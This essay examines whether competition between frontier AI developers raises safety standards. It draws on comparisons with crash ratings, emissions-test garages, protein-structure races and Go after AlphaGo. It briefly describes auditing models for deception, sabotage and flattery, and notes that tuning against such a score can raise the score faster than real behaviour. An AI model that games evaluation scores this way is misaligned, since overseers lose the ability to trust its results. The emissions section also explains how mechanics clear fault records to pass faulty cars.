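# Does Competition from Powerful New Technology Raise Standards? The Case of AI

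## What the claim says and how to test it

A race to the top is competition in which one actor's higher standard leads others to match or exceed it. In a race to the bottom, each actor lowers a costly standard for fear that rivals will lower theirs. Lawyers and political scientists have argued about both patterns for decades, mostly in connection with company law and pollution rules. In artificial intelligence, the argument is about frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. When one of them releases a better system than its rivals have, or makes a promise they haven't made, the others must decide how to respond. Some people in the field think these responses raise everyone's standards, including those for safety, while others think they mainly bring risky systems to market sooner.

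Both sides of the debate can cite events from the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress and for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied on X that his company would do the same, which raised a standard, at least on paper. Product launches continued, however, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports. On 7 October Anthropic released a cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface. Google Cloud announced a workplace agent a day later. If a company launches a product earlier to keep up with a rival but doesn't change how it tests the product, competition has raised only the pace. The dates alone can't show that any of these three companies did that, since each also has its own release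 schedule, but launches this close together are what people who worry about a race have in mind.

### The chain

Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, staff, funding or standing that an organisation expects if it does not answer a rival's move. The claim that such pressure raises standards is really several claims in a row:

1. A new product shows what is possible.
2. Rivals and the communities around them feel pressure.
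3. They respond.
4. The response improves the thing that matters.
5. The improvement lasts and reaches everyone.

It is easy to show that rivals responded and then to talk as if everyone were safer. But the chain can break anywhere.

This process can fail at the first step, because rivals can't copy a safeguard that the leader is unable to build. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities in a developer's models to safeguards the developer promises to have in place. The announcement quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the level of security needed to keep the most capable state hackers away from a model is "currently not possible".

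Competition may also fail to create pressure for higher standards. A user who gets wrong answers from a model can switch to another, but if the model helps somebody else make a weapon, the harm falls on people who were never customers. Economists call a harm or benefit to people other than the decision-maker an externality, and ordinary buyers have little reason to punish a company for this kind of harm.

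A company that feels pressure may respond by cutting its price or moving its launch date, which may cost less than better testing. Even a response aimed at safety can fail to improve it, for instance when a company writes a policy but doesn't change how it works. A real improvement may also fade once the rival that prompted it falls behind or changes strategy.

Reach matters more for some dangers than for others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If four of them cut their risk to 0.2% and the fifth changes nothing, the total falls to about 2.8%. That is a large improvement, but nearly three quarters of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer. If the fifth instead takes advantage of the others' caution to hurry, and its risk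 rises to 10%, the total rises to about 10.7%, which is higher than before the others improved.

### Performance, safety practice and disclosure

A standard is a level of performance, safety practice or disclosure that an organisation holds itself to. Performance covers what a product can do, how reliably and at what price. Safety practice covers what the organisation does to prevent harm, including the tests it runs, the safeguards it builds, how well it protects its models from theft and whether it will hold back a model. Disclosure is what it tells outsiders, for example in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

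Outsiders can see some of these more easily than others. Customers notice a better or cheaper model as soon as they use it, and anyone can read a system card, but what a company does in the weeks before a release is visible mostly to its own staff. Since rivals and buyers can react only to what they see, one would expect competition to affect performance most and safety practice least. For example, Anthropic says Haiku 5.5 costs about 75% less to run than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Customers benefit from that, but they can't learn from it how the company tested the model.

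Disclosure can improve even as commitments loosen. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced regular Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and the safeguards around them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which the company describes as nonbinding. In the same document, the company narrowed what it promises to do regardless of what its rivals do. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still rests largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Counting published pages would make the change look like progress, while counting firm promises might not.

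Governments do something similar. Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition between countries over labour rights and found that developing countries competed by changing how strictly they enforced their labour laws, not by changing the laws. Comparing only the written laws would have missed this competition.

Performance and safety partly overlap. A model that lies to its users is both a poor product and an unsafe one, so a company that fixes the lying improves performance and safety together. Competition is most likely to raise safety standards in cases like this, and less likely to do so when customers never notice a precaution's benefit.

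### Three routes for pressure

Copying is the simplest way competition could raise standards. A company that builds a safeguard and stays in business shows its rivals that the safeguard works and roughly what it costs. Anthropic developed classifiers, smaller programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it activated a wider set of safeguards that includes them, and it says the cost to the company was reasonable. Some other developers have since adopted similar classifiers. Copying can happen without pressure from buyers if a rival is willing to add a safeguard but unsure about it. It does little to change a rival that knows the safeguard works but would rather not pay for it.

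Competition could also raise safety standards through customers, but only if safer products win sales. For that to happen, buyers have to be able to tell which product is safer and care enough to act on it. A bank that fears leaks of its data may well do both. Someone who wants help with homework has no way to compare two companies' precautions against bioweapons. We need evidence to know whether customers in general reward safer models.

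The last route is reputation among peers, staff and regulators. Researchers with a choice of employers may prefer a careful one, and regulators can cite a company that falls visibly behind its rivals as an example. Reputation can influence safety practices that customers ignore, because researchers and officials understand them better. But it depends on disclosure, and it has less influence on a company that has little standing to lose or recruits people who don't share the concern. However, once regulators turn a common practice into law, every company they cover has a reason to comply that has nothing to do with its competitors.

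### From company charters to car exhausts

The older of the two phrases grew out of American company law. In 1890 New Jersey passed a permissive incorporation law with low fees, and Delaware copied it to attract companies. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, in a 1933 dissent, called this rivalry between states a race of "laxity". In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary argued in the *Yale Law Journal* for national standards to stop the race.

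Defenders of the system called it a race to the top instead. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lays out the two positions. Critics say that states please the managers who choose where to incorporate, which harms shareholders. Defenders answer that managers need investors' money, so competition in the capital markets compels them to offer shareholders rules that restrain managers. Both sides agree that states compete for fees, but they disagree about whether managers' or shareholders' preferences decide the outcome. The argument about AI involves a similar disagreement.

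David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known case for the upward version. His book *Trading Up* (1995) names the spread of strict rules from one place to others the California effect. His prime example is car exhaust. Ma and Woods (2022) explain in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, a radio interview with Vogel, that Los Angeles had very bad air in the 1970s and California sought a special exception in the federal Clean Air Act so that it could set stricter limits than the rest of the country. Other jurisdictions later adopted similar standards. Carmakers have good reason to go along because they must meet the strict limits to sell in a large market, and they often save money by building to one specification.

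For cars, the international evidence mostly supports him. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (2013) analysed when 129 countries adopted emission standards and concluded that there was a race to the top, in poor countries as well as rich ones, because governments wanted their exporters to stay competitive. Perkins and Neumayer's *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* looked at developing countries that export cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards, and also found evidence consistent with standards rising through trade. But the pattern does not extend to everything California does. Fredriksson and Millimet's *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?* (2002) used data on what industry in each American state spent on reducing all kinds of pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California".

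The mechanism in the car studies begins with a law that barred carmakers from selling in California if they ignored the state's limits. The law set a floor, a minimum standard that every actor must meet, and trade spread it to other places. When an AI company publishes a strict safety policy, its rivals can ignore it and keep selling. The success of the California effect is therefore weaker evidence that voluntary races raise standards than the shared vocabulary suggests.

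### Anthropic, Adler and Rinehart

In AI, the phrase "race to the top" is most closely associated with Anthropic. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, the company lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its values. It says it wants a dynamic in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems", and adds that the market agrees. The Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was Anthropic's main tool for creating that dynamic. In an earlier version, Anthropic hoped the policy would be a prototype for other companies and perhaps inform regulators. The announcement of version 3.0 defines a race to the top as one in which companies have reason "to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards".

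In that announcement, Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that the principles behind these frameworks helped to shape early AI laws. The company had hoped that models crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it says this mostly did not happen. The tests were too ambiguous to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

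A company that builds frontier models has an interest in believing that its presence makes other developers safer, so its account of its influence needs checking against what those developers did and when. Anthropic does not appear to claim that setting an example is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices made by its builders and the societies that govern it, and he sets out principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps his company has taken.

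Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, still thinks the phrase "race to the top" misleads people. He has called the global race towards artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). In his newsletter post "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'" (*Clear-Eyed AI*, April 2025), he grants that competition does some good. Customers get upset when a model is untrustworthy, companies hurry to repair it, and once one finds a fix, its rivals come under pressure to find one too. But he objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He uses the term "adoption problem" for the challenge of getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, which Adler takes as a sign that the race, if there is one, is not very fast. He wants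 the law to set a minimum safety standard for competing developers.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, is more hopeful. Despite its title, *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) makes a case that competition is raising standards. By alignment he means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Rinehart argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for checking them. One is Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to test a model for deception, sabotage or flattery, with a second model scoring the transcripts. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says his team now has an imperfect but very useful measure to improve on. Rinehart reports that scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply at Anthropic over 2025, and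 that Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.

Rinehart's evidence concerns how models behave in tests, an area where performance and safety overlap and even Adler expects competition to help. It is less informative about security or willingness to delay a launch. When developers tune models against a score, the models may also improve on that score faster than they improve in use. Rinehart makes an exception for xAI, which he calls "a different story altogether", and leaves open whether checking can keep pace with capability. The falling scores are compatible with his explanation, but also with researchers getting better at a problem they would have worked on anyway.

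### Four questions

Four questions help to separate explanations like these, in AI and elsewhere.

1. Which standard moved: performance, safety practice or disclosure?
2. How far did it move, and how soon?
3. Who did not follow?
4. Would it have happened without competition?

Measuring the size of a change requires data from before and after the rival's move. Its speed should be judged relative to the danger. A delay of 17 months is short in the car industry, where a model stays on sale for years, but long in AI. Checking who did not follow the rival matters most when a single careless actor can cause the harm. When the benefit goes to whoever adopts the better product, as with a more reliable chatbot, a few laggards mostly hurt themselves and their customers.

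The hardest question is whether competition caused the improvement. An improvement that follows a rival's move may have come from a new law, a scandal or published research. It helps to compare organisations that had much to lose to the rival with others that had little. If both improved equally, competition probably was not the reason. Dates can also help separate the effect of competition from that of regulation. California, New York and the European Union have all moved to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so a framework that first appears after such a rule takes effect is weak evidence of a race to the top. The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months of Anthropic's are better evidence because they came before those rules, though a company can also publish early because it expects regulation.

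## Car crash ratings, emissions tests and races between laboratories

The effects of competition are easier to see in some fields outside AI, where researchers can measure quality well and compare thousands of products or organisations. These effects differ a lot. After an independent programme began publishing crash scores in 1997, carmakers competed to build safer cars. Garages in New York State with more rivals nearby passed more cars in pollution tests, apparently including many that should have failed. Biologists racing to publish first produced their lowest-quality work on the proteins that other scientists most wanted to understand.

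### Crash ratings

Until 1997, carmakers had to meet only basic legal requirements for crash protection, according to Parkers' *Crash test video shows how car safety has improved in 20 years*. In February of that year the European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, published Britain's first independent scores, for seven small cars. Its testers crashed each car head-on and ran a trolley with a deformable barrier into the driver's door at 30 mph. They combined the results into a rating of up to four stars for how well the car protected the people inside. Pedestrian protection got a separate rating, based on laboratory tests of the bonnet and bumper. The Ford Fiesta did best of the seven, with three stars, according to *Euro NCAP*, a page by the AA, the British motoring organisation. The Rover 100 got one star and went off sale a few months later.

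Carmakers attacked the tests, saying that they would have to build cars like battering rams to pass and that a four-star car was impossible, according to the AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months later, Volvo's S40 was the only one of 13 family cars to earn four stars (Euro NCAP, 1997).

The S40 probably wasn't a response to the first ratings, even though only five months separated them. Carmakers take years to develop a model, so Volvo must have settled most of the design before the ratings came out. But the S40 showed that the industry was wrong about what was possible, and carmakers lost their best excuse.

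Renault is a better example of competitive pressure. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* says the company was so disappointed by its Laguna's three stars that it made safety a priority in later models. The next Mégane got four stars. In 2001 a new Laguna, with better head protection in side impacts and seatbelts that did less damage to the chest, got five on a scale that Euro NCAP had by then extended. Matthew Avery, who has worked with Euro NCAP since the beginning, says in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* that this was when manufacturers really began competing for stars. By his account, that competition took about four years to develop.

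Buyers' attitudes changed in the same period. The head of the research centre Thatcham told Parkers that many motorists still chose not to wear a seatbelt in 1997, but were demanding airbags a few years later. The ratings may have created some of this demand as well as meeting it. But most of these accounts come from motoring magazines or from people involved in the tests, and none separates the effect of the ratings from that of new laws or cheaper technology. Max Mosley says in Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* that thousands of people are alive because of the programme and its effects. That may well be true, but Mosley was Euro NCAP's first chairman and so is not a neutral judge.

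Higher star ratings help only if better-rated cars protect people better in real crashes. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* reviews several studies of this. Hackney used ratings from an older American programme to study fatal crashes between 1978 and 1992, and found that drivers of highly rated cars were less likely to die in head-on collisions. Lie and Tingvall compared Euro NCAP ratings with injuries in two-vehicle crashes. The risk of severe or fatal injury differed with a car's rating, but the risk of minor injury did not. These researchers studied people who had already crashed, so the results can't simply reflect safer drivers having fewer accidents, although differences in speed or seatbelt use could still affect them.

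*Side impact motor vehicle crashes* found a less neat pattern among American adults in the back seat whose car was hit on their own side between 2011 and 2014. The share with serious or fatal injuries was 1.9% in cars with a "good" side-crash rating, 8.2% in "acceptable" cars, 3.2% in "marginal" ones and 1.6% in "poor" ones. Only 411 people in this group were in rated cars, and fewer than a tenth were in each of the two middle categories, so I would not read much into the order of these figures. Seatbelts made a much clearer difference, with the odds of serious or fatal injury about six times as high for people not wearing one.

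A carmaker that cares more about ratings than safety will strengthen whatever the test hits. The best way to detect this is to introduce a new kind of crash and test existing cars before anyone has time to redesign them. If they score much worse, the earlier progress was partly specific to the old tests. Euro NCAP did add a crash into a pole, and Volvo asked for its S70 to be tested to show that the car's head-protecting airbag would meet the new requirements. The S70 passed, and Euro NCAP raised its rating from the high three stars it had held since 1998 to four. The airbag had been standard since the 1998 model year, so in this case Volvo had built in protection before the programme gave credit for it.

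But Volvo chose to take the pole test, presumably because it expected to pass, and a company with a weaker car had no reason to volunteer. We can therefore infer very little from the S70's result about how many other carmakers had designed their cars around the old test.

Pedestrians gained less from the early ratings. In the first round no car scored more than two points for protecting them, which Global NCAP takes as a sign that manufacturers weren't designing with them in mind. Even the S70, which earned four stars for protecting occupants, protected pedestrians' legs poorly. Euro NCAP published both kinds of score, but car buyers benefit directly only from occupant protection. Harm to pedestrians is an externality, so buyers will pay to prevent it only if they care about strangers.

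Better pedestrian scores do seem to help. Strandroth and colleagues, another team in the review, found less severe injuries among pedestrians hit by cars with higher Euro NCAP pedestrian ratings. However, a German study, *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre*, cautions that it is debated how well laboratory results carry over to real roads.

### Emissions inspections

Almost all the benefit of an emissions test goes to strangers. The owner of a car that fails has to pay for repairs or scrap it, while everyone nearby gets cleaner air, so the owner would often prefer a dishonest test.

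*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined how competition affects garages that test car emissions in New York State. The state licenses private garages to do the tests and sets the price, which was then about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't discount the test, but they can attract customers by being lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

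A dishonest mechanic can easily help a faulty car pass an emissions test. Cars built since 1996 have a computer that records faults in the engine and exhaust system. Disconnecting the battery or using a diagnostic tool erases the record. The computer then has to rerun its checks while the car is driven, and the indicator for each check stays "unset" until that check is complete. The rules allow two unset indicators in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and one in newer cars. If the mechanic times the test well, the car passes before its computer has detected the fault again.

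The researchers obtained the results of about 28 million of these computer-based tests, done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. For each garage, they counted the others within 0.2 miles, roughly two city blocks. They estimated how the chance of passing changed with the number of garages nearby, holding constant the car's make, model, age and mileage, the area and the year of the test.

Each additional nearby competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.089 percentage points. About 7,000 of every 100,000 cars fail, and one more competitor reduces that number by 89, or about 1.3%. The first competitor probably has about three times the average effect, and pass rates keep rising until a garage has five or six. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no garage had had a competitor within 0.2 miles.

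Garages close to each other might also pass more cars because their mechanics learn tricks from one another, not because they compete. To check this, the researchers looked at 442 garages that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of the New York City police or an electricity company. These garages can't lose customers, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours. Competition also had almost no effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

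The most telling comparison is between cars from before 2001, which the rule about unset indicators makes easier to pass dishonestly, and newer cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars, but the effect was close to zero for the newer ones. This suggests that competition encouraged dishonest passes, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason why the number of nearby garages would matter only for older cars.

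New garages responded most to competition. As the number of neighbouring garages increased, their pass rates rose at least three times as steeply as those of established garages. Most new garages don't last (40% closed within a year), and because prices were fixed, they couldn't use discounts to attract their first customers. Strict garages were also rarer where there was competition. About 10.9% of garages with no close neighbour were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of garages that had close neighbours.

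Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't prove causation, since the number of competitors around a garage isn't random. They also inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it. Their estimate of the harm is less reliable than their other findings. They suggest that the extra passes added as much pollution as another million cars on the road. This assumes that each wrongly passed car pollutes about 20 times as much as an average one, and even then the 39,000 extra passes would add only as much pollution as 780,000 average cars.

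All of this happened even though New York's emissions limits applied to every car in the study. Inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 overt and covert audits in 2010, after which the state revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended 109. The weak point was that the garages enforcing the limits depended on the goodwill of the people whose cars they tested. The same problem can arise in any industry where companies choose and pay their own examiners, and accountants call the search for a lenient one "audit shopping".

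Competition doesn't always corrupt in this way. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional reaction. Neither condition seems likely to have helped much in New York. Garages sold a standardised test at a fixed price, which left little room to specialise, and few people get upset about slightly dirty exhaust.

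### The race to publish

Scientists compete for credit, much of which goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies how this affects the quality of research in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Typically a team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and adjusts a model of the protein until the model fits the pattern the X-rays make. Spending longer on this usually gives a better structure, but also gives other teams more time to publish first.

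Their model of this trade-off predicts that the most important proteins will end up with the worst structures. Scientists can often tell in advance which proteins will attract attention, so more teams try to work on those. Each team then has more reason to fear losing the race, and stops improving its structure sooner.

To test this, the two economists used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals require biologists to deposit their structures. They studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. The data end in 2018, before AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, changed the field.

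To measure how promising a protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, they predicted how many citations the resulting paper would get in its first three years. The prediction used only what a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism and gene it came from, and the number of papers already written about it. They call the protein's predicted citation rank its potential. This measure is rough, accounting for about 18% of the variation in actual citation ranks, but scientists also have to guess when they choose a project.

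For quality they combined three scores that the archive calculates or checks itself, so that authors can't inflate them:

- Resolution measures how much fine detail the X-ray data contain.
- R-free measures how well the model fits the roughly 10% of the data that the scientist set aside while building it.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an angle that is probably a mistake.

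All three concern how well the scientists did the work. None of them depends on how interesting the protein is.

Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential proteins were the subject of a race, and the rate for high-potential ones was 3.8 percentage points higher. Teams finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter. The time estimate is less certain than the other results because the archive doesn't record when a team began trying to grow its crystal, which can be the slowest part.

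High-potential proteins may be harder to solve, but that seems to explain only a small part of why their structures were worse. Large proteins are harder, and adding measures of size to the analysis tripled the share of variation in quality that it could explain. Doing so shrank the estimated effect of potential by only about a tenth. High-potential structures were also worse when the economists compared structures from the same lead scientist, so the gap isn't just due to careless scientists choosing glamorous projects.

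A stronger test compares ordinary laboratories with scientists who have less reason to race. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded structural genomics groups have solved protein structures in order to cover as many different kinds of protein as possible. They publish a paper on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. For the least promising proteins, the two kinds of laboratory produced work of about equal quality. Between low-potential and high-potential proteins, quality dropped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups, and by 0.39 more than that in the other laboratories. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the two drops should have been equal.

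The drop of 0.26 could reflect some difficulty that the size measures miss, or it could be an effect of competition, since these groups may also care a little about priority. Hill and Stein attribute only the remaining 0.4 to competition and consider this a conservative estimate.

They also ran a survey experiment in which they controlled the amount of competition. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing and others that this was unlikely. Those facing a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, and the others said 17. Those with a likely rival also planned slightly fewer checks before submitting, such as repeating key experiments, which lowered an index of carefulness by 3.4%. A larger survey of 8,237 scientists found similar tendencies in most of the other fields it covered, including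 immunology and optics. The answers were hypothetical, only about one in ten scientists replied, and the effect on checks was small compared with the effect on time. Still, the results support the claim that competition itself makes scientists hurry.

Researchers generally need a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better to design a drug around a protein's structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures in the study fall short of that. Other teams eventually make up most of the lost quality, but they usually have to begin again with a new crystal. In a hypothetical example from Hill and Stein, a careful team reaches 2.5 ångströms in a year. If it rushes, it publishes at 3.0 ångströms after six months, and a second team then needs another full year to reach 2.5. Using an estimate of $120,000 to redo a typical structure, Hill and Stein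 put the total cost of such repairs since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

On the other hand, scientists who only want to know roughly what a protein does can use the rushed structure six months earlier. Fear of losing may also make teams work harder. The cost estimate excludes these benefits, so it doesn't show that science would be better off without races.

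### Why the results differ

Competition among carmakers and among garages improved what customers wanted and could see. Car buyers wanted to survive a crash and could see the star ratings. Many car owners in New York wanted a pass more than an honest emissions test, and they could see whether a garage had passed them. To these customers a lenient garage offered better service, but the extra pollution harmed other people. The exceptions also fit this explanation. Competition did little for pedestrians in the early ratings, and it had no visible effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely than others to switch garages.

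Making quality visible isn't enough to raise standards if nobody rewards it. Since 2013, the Protein Data Bank has run an automatic quality report on every new X-ray structure before accepting it, and in 2014 it ran reports on all the older ones. Any expert can now look up how good a structure is, but careers still depend heavily on publishing first. The first paper to describe the structure of the coronavirus spike protein received more than 10,000 citations in five years, and a careful second version would be very unlikely to get as many. I suspect that publishing the scores helps users avoid bad structures more than it slows researchers down, although the study doesn't test this.

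Being first is also less of an advantage in some markets than in others. Volvo got good publicity from the first four-star car, but Renault could still earn as many stars later and attract buyers who cared about safety. The ratings therefore gave carmakers a reason to keep improving. A scientist who comes second can't win the same prize by doing the work better. Where releasing before a rival brings a large and lasting gain, known as a first-mover advantage, spending extra months on checking means giving up a lot, even if everyone agrees that the checking improves the result.

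These cases show three different things that can be changed. Euro NCAP changed what buyers knew, and structural genomics groups changed what scientists were paid to do. In emissions testing, the stricter limit on unset indicators made cheating harder. The effect of competition on newer cars almost disappeared, even though their owners presumably wanted to pass as much as anyone. A better label for garages would not have solved the problem, because drivers who wanted a lenient garage would have used the label to find one.

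AI companies face a mix of these incentives. A more capable model can win customers much as a five-star rating does, while precautions that protect people other than the customer are more like pedestrian protection or an honest emissions test. If launching first brings a lasting advantage, a developer has the same reason as a structural biologist to cut its checks short. Some of its mistakes would also be harder to correct than an inaccurate protein structure, because a company can't take back copies of a model that people have downloaded.

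## Go, chess and protein science after DeepMind's systems

Between 2016 and 2020, Google's AI company DeepMind built programs that outclassed everyone else at Go, chess and predicting the shapes of proteins. Afterwards, professional Go players made better moves, rival chess programs became stronger, and other laboratories built protein predictors close to DeepMind's in accuracy. These are the best cases for the view that powerful new technology raises standards. In each case the standard that rose was performance, usually within a few years. The cases differ in who improved and in how much of the improvement we can credit to DeepMind.

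### AlphaGo and the professionals

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion from South Korea. Many experts had expected this to take another decade, according to *From games to biology and beyond*, by DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2026). *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of AlphaGo's moves was so unusual that the program calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it.

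A later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017. Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). A few months later, that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned the game entirely by playing against itself.

Lee said that his defeat had made him realise he must study more. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether professionals in general got better, using more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The analysis covered only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work had found most of the learning from AI.

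The researchers scored each move with KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score is 100% minus the difference. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional scores 97%.

Scores changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. The researchers compared players with their own earlier results, so the rise isn't only due to stronger players replacing weaker ones who retired.

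They also measured how early each game departed from all earlier games in their records. If a game repeats an earlier one for nine moves and first differs on the tenth, its novelty index is 60 minus 10, or 50. The index tends to fall over time because each new game leaves fewer untried sequences for later players, but it jumped after AlphaGo.

Novel moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored about 0.6 percentage points lower than a familiar one, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap. These gains are small on any one move, but they add up because a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the better play or only came with it.

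### Copying or learning

A player could produce much of this pattern by memorising the programs' moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked separately at later parts of the game. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, which leaves nothing to recite. Quality still rose in moves 21 to 50.
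- They picked out the moves that players made just after an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred line. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. If humans had only been copying novelties from the programs, their games should now have looked less original, but the jump in novelty hardly changed.

Memorisation alone therefore seems unlikely. The tests rule out partial copying less reliably, because programs often rate several moves almost equally. A professional who had learned another program's top-rated move might be counted as departing from KataGo's.

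An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), looked more closely at when the improvement began by scoring about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. Players had been able to study AlphaGo's games since March 2016, but their moves barely improved for the next year and a half. Their opening play got markedly better only after October 2017, when volunteers released Leela Zero, an open-source program. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it had chosen, whereas programs like Leela Zero let a professional try any move, see how it changed the estimated chance of winning, and see how the program would reply.

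The improvement appeared only in the first 50 moves of a game, with no visible gain in moves 51 to 140. Professionals on military service who could not use the programs showed no improvement. They serve as a comparison group, like the New York garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, but the comparison is weaker because soldiers probably also had less time to practise.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied another 749,190 moves played around the time a Go program was publicly released. They too found that most of the improvement came early in the game, and players' choices moved closer to the program's suggestions.

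Access to a good program clearly mattered, but the effect of competition is harder to judge. AlphaGo didn't enter tournaments or take players' prize money. The competitive pressure presumably came from other professionals, since a player who ignored the programs would soon face opponents who had studied them. None of these studies separates the effect of that pressure from the benefit of having a better teacher.

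Competition also gave players a reason to cheat. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online match in a tournament with $175,000 in total prize money. The Korean study compared the first 50 moves of that match with those of her other games. On average, each move lowered her chance of winning by 1.02 percentage points, compared with 2.35 points normally. She confessed two months later.

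### New openings, but fewer of them

Although players played new moves earlier in their games, their play also became more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined the first eight alternating moves in each corner of the board. Over centuries, players have worked out standard sequences for these moves that leave both sides roughly even. The most popular sequence of the AI era had almost never appeared before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%. Each year's four most popular sequences together made up between 8% and 13% of those played before the programs arrived, and as much as 37% afterwards.

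Another measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of each sequence's share, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20. The best players converged most. By 2021 the ten most common sequences accounted for 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that strong players can learn more than weaker ones from a program that recommends moves without explaining them.

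These findings are compatible with the rise in novelty, because a new sequence can become the one that everybody plays. The new sequences were also better balanced between the two sides, which is what players want. Professionals spent less time on these early moves and more on later positions that they couldn't prepare for.

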